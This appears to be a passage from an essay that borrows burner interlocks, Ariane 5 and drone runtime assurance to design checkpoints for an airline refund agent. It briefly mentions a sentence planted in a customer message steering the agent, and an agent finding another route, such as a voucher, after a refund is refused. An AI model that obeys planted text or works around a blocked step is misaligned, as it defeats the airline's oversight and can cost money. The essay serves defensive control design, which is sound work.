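Carrone describes how identical backups failed together on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A number became too large for the software in the backup navigation unit, which shut down. The active unit ran the same software and shut down for the same reason at most 72 milliseconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up. Two copies of one model checking the same refund could also fail together, and an agent that reads an error message as a booking record makes much the same mistake as the main computer.

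The airline can estimate an error rate from tests instead. If the gate refuses all 680 or so forbidden refunds in a test, the probability that it will approve such a request is below 0.0044 with 95% confidence. This assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the gate will receive. The estimate does not hold for an attacker, who chooses requests because they are unusual.

### Where a burner and an agent differ

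A burner can do very few things. If its fan, damper, igniter, pilot valve and main valve each have two positions, there are 32 combinations, and an engineer can decide in advance which are safe. An agent that writes to customers can produce any text. If it can also run commands, it may be able to create a new tool in seconds, whereas Lundteigen notes that even people find hardwired logic laborious to change. The stage table makes the refund more like the burner because it fixes the reservation, the amount and the number of uses, but it limits the wording of the e-mail much less.

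A burner's flame detector responds to the flame itself, regardless of what command the control has sent. The airline's gate has weaker evidence that R is cancelled. It can check the booking system instead of relying on the agent's claim, but the cancellation tool writes the status recorded there. If the tool updates the status without releasing the seat, the gate will pass an incomplete cancellation. The payment provider's record is better evidence for the refund, because neither the agent nor the airline writes it.

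Burner controls also check whether a sensor can give both readings. In Fireye's *BurnerPRO Troubleshooting*, the control confirms between cycles that the air switch has changed position, because a switch that is stuck or that someone has bypassed would always indicate airflow. The airline could add a similar check with little effort by looking up R just before and just after the cancellation. The lookup should return "active" the first time and "cancelled" the second. A faulty lookup that always returns "cancelled" would fail the first check.

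The parts of a burner also have a safe rest position. A typical shutdown valve needs power or air pressure to stay open, and a spring closes it when that supply is lost, so a power cut leaves the burner safe. The airline can refuse by default every action that has not started, but no similar physical mechanism will complete or reverse a half-finished transaction.

Faults in plants and agents also have different causes. Valves stick and wires break for physical reasons, and data from a thousand similar valves help estimate how likely the next one is to fail. An agent's errors depend on what it has just read, and a single sentence planted in a customer's message can change its behavior. Plants can be attacked too. Carrone includes hacking among the ways control systems fail, and Lundteigen reports growing interest in combining hardware and software logic so that critical functions survive an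 attack. But λ in the calculation above covers only unintended failures.

Finally, an agent may try another route when a step is blocked, for example by offering a voucher after a refund is refused. Gas flowing to a furnace does not adapt in this way when a valve closes. The nearest equivalent in a plant is the operator, who has a production target and can get around an interlock that keeps stopping the equipment. Many accident reports involving interlocks describe a deliberate bypass.

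Engineers' defences against bypassing are therefore more relevant to agents than their defences against broken valves. Burch and colleagues tell testers to carry a fixed number of jumpers, the wires used to bypass a switch, and to account for each one afterwards. Any hand valve that could cut off a safety device must be a type that locks only in the open position. For an agent, the equivalents are keeping a count of temporary exceptions to the gate's rules and making sure the agent's own account cannot turn the gate off.

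### When shutting down is dangerous

Some plants have the airline's problem too, because stopping everything at once would be dangerous. Even in the burner shutdown in *UFC 3-430-11*, the fans keep running after the fuel is off, to clear what is left in the furnace. A shutdown that cut power to everything would skip this step.

Lundteigen gives the example of an emergency button that makes a crane drop its load. Dropping the load may be safe if the area below is empty, but it could kill somebody standing there. Some valves are also more dangerous if they close accidentally than if they stay open. In such cases, engineers may reverse the usual design so that the equipment acts only when it receives a signal, and losing the signal changes nothing. The emergency function then needs a reliable power supply, often including a battery.

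An airline that has cancelled a booking is in a similar position. The transfer to an employee and the payment lookup have to keep working when the agent fails, so they should not share a server or network connection with the agent.

### Backup controllers for unpredictable software

Robots and drones fall between burners and agents because their hardware obeys known physical laws, but the software that steers them may be as hard to predict as a language model. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, describes a method called runtime assurance. A small program, the enforcer, checks every command before it reaches the equipment and replaces unsafe commands with safe ones. For a drone that must stay inside a fenced area, the safe command could be to hover. Because the enforcer is small, engineers can verify it thoroughly even if they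 cannot verify the rest of the software.

The enforcer has to act before the drone reaches the fence, because a moving drone takes time to stop. De Niza and colleagues therefore define a set C of enforceable states. A state s belongs to C only if some action α is certain to keep the drone in C:

R(α, s) ⊆ C

R(α, s) is the set of states the drone could be in at the end of the next control period if it takes action α. The symbol ⊆ means that all of these states are in C, which contains only positions inside the fence. Because every state in C has such an action, the enforcer always has another safe move. If the drone can travel 0.5 metres in one period and another metre before a correction takes effect, the enforcer has to take over once the drone is within 1.5 metres of the fence.

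Before the agent cancels R, the airline can therefore check whether every state that could follow has an action that is certain to lead to an acceptable result. If only the agent can issue refunds, the check fails, because the agent might stop. The airline could instead let a separate program pay the $300, and could test the payment method before allowing the cancellation. The half-finished state could then be resolved without the agent. Even so, no action in the airline's system is as dependable as hovering, since the payment provider may reject the refund or fail to reply.

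De Niza and colleagues also deal with software that produces no command. They add a second enforcer that runs just before each deadline and issues a default command if the main software has not finished. A gate cannot enforce the ten-minute refund deadline, but a backup program with a timer could similarly issue the refund if the agent has not done so just before the deadline.

The agent's own refund request may then arrive late. De Niza and colleagues face the same problem with drone commands, because a late command is based on old sensor readings. They let each application decide how to handle it. For refunds, the single-use request identifier prevents a late request from causing a second refund, provided both programs use the same identifier.

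They tested the method on a small drone that a person steered with a game controller, which made the commands as unpredictable as those of a learned system. Six cameras tracked the drone's position. The enforcer used the theorem prover Z3, which sometimes took too long to check a command. When that happened, the deadline enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. They don't report how many flights they made, so the test shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how reliable it is.

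### What the airline can borrow

The principle that a plant's safety system should be independent applies almost directly to agent checkpoints. A plant's safety system has its own sensor, and the airline's gate should likewise query the booking system itself instead of reusing the lookup result that the harness gave to the model. If the agent and the gate both rely on one stored copy of the booking, a single outdated entry causes errors in both. The gate should also hold the credentials for the payment provider, so that the agent can pay only through the gate.

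The airline can borrow a stronger form of default refusal from physical plants than a gate that blocks calls when its checks are inconclusive. Lundteigen's circuit needs a continuous current to keep the plant running. Similarly, a refund permission could expire after 60 seconds unless the gate renewed it. If the gate crashed or lost its connection, every permission would lapse within a minute without anyone revoking it.

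A burner's lockout is latched, meaning that it stays in force after its cause has gone. This prevents a faulty burner from repeatedly starting and failing. The airline should latch a fault when the interrupted step may already have taken effect. If the connection to the payment provider drops during a refund and returns a minute later, the agent can't tell from the working connection whether the provider paid. An outage before the cancellation needs no latch, because the agent can wait and then continue.

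Clearing a fault should require a deliberate reset, but a person's decision alone should not be enough. The shutoff valves in *UFC 3-430-11* need a manual reset, and they don't operate until every limit control is in its safe position. Similarly, if an employee tries to clear a refund whose outcome is unknown, the airline's software should first query the provider and keep the fault open if there is still no definite answer. The employee can then escalate the case but cannot clear it just to empty a queue.

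Trapped keys are a mechanical version of single-use permissions. An electric kiln may have one key that fits both its power switch and its door. While the power is on, the switch holds the key. Turning the power off releases the key, which can then unlock the door. The power cannot come back on until somebody locks the door and returns the key to the switch. Because there is only one key, nobody has to remember the order of the steps.

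For the airline, a confirmed cancellation would release a key for refunding R, and the refund would use it up. Metal keys are hard to copy, but plants still strictly control duplicates because a spare would let somebody open the door with the power on. Software can copy a digital key easily, so the gate has to keep the only valid record of which keys exist and which the agent has used.
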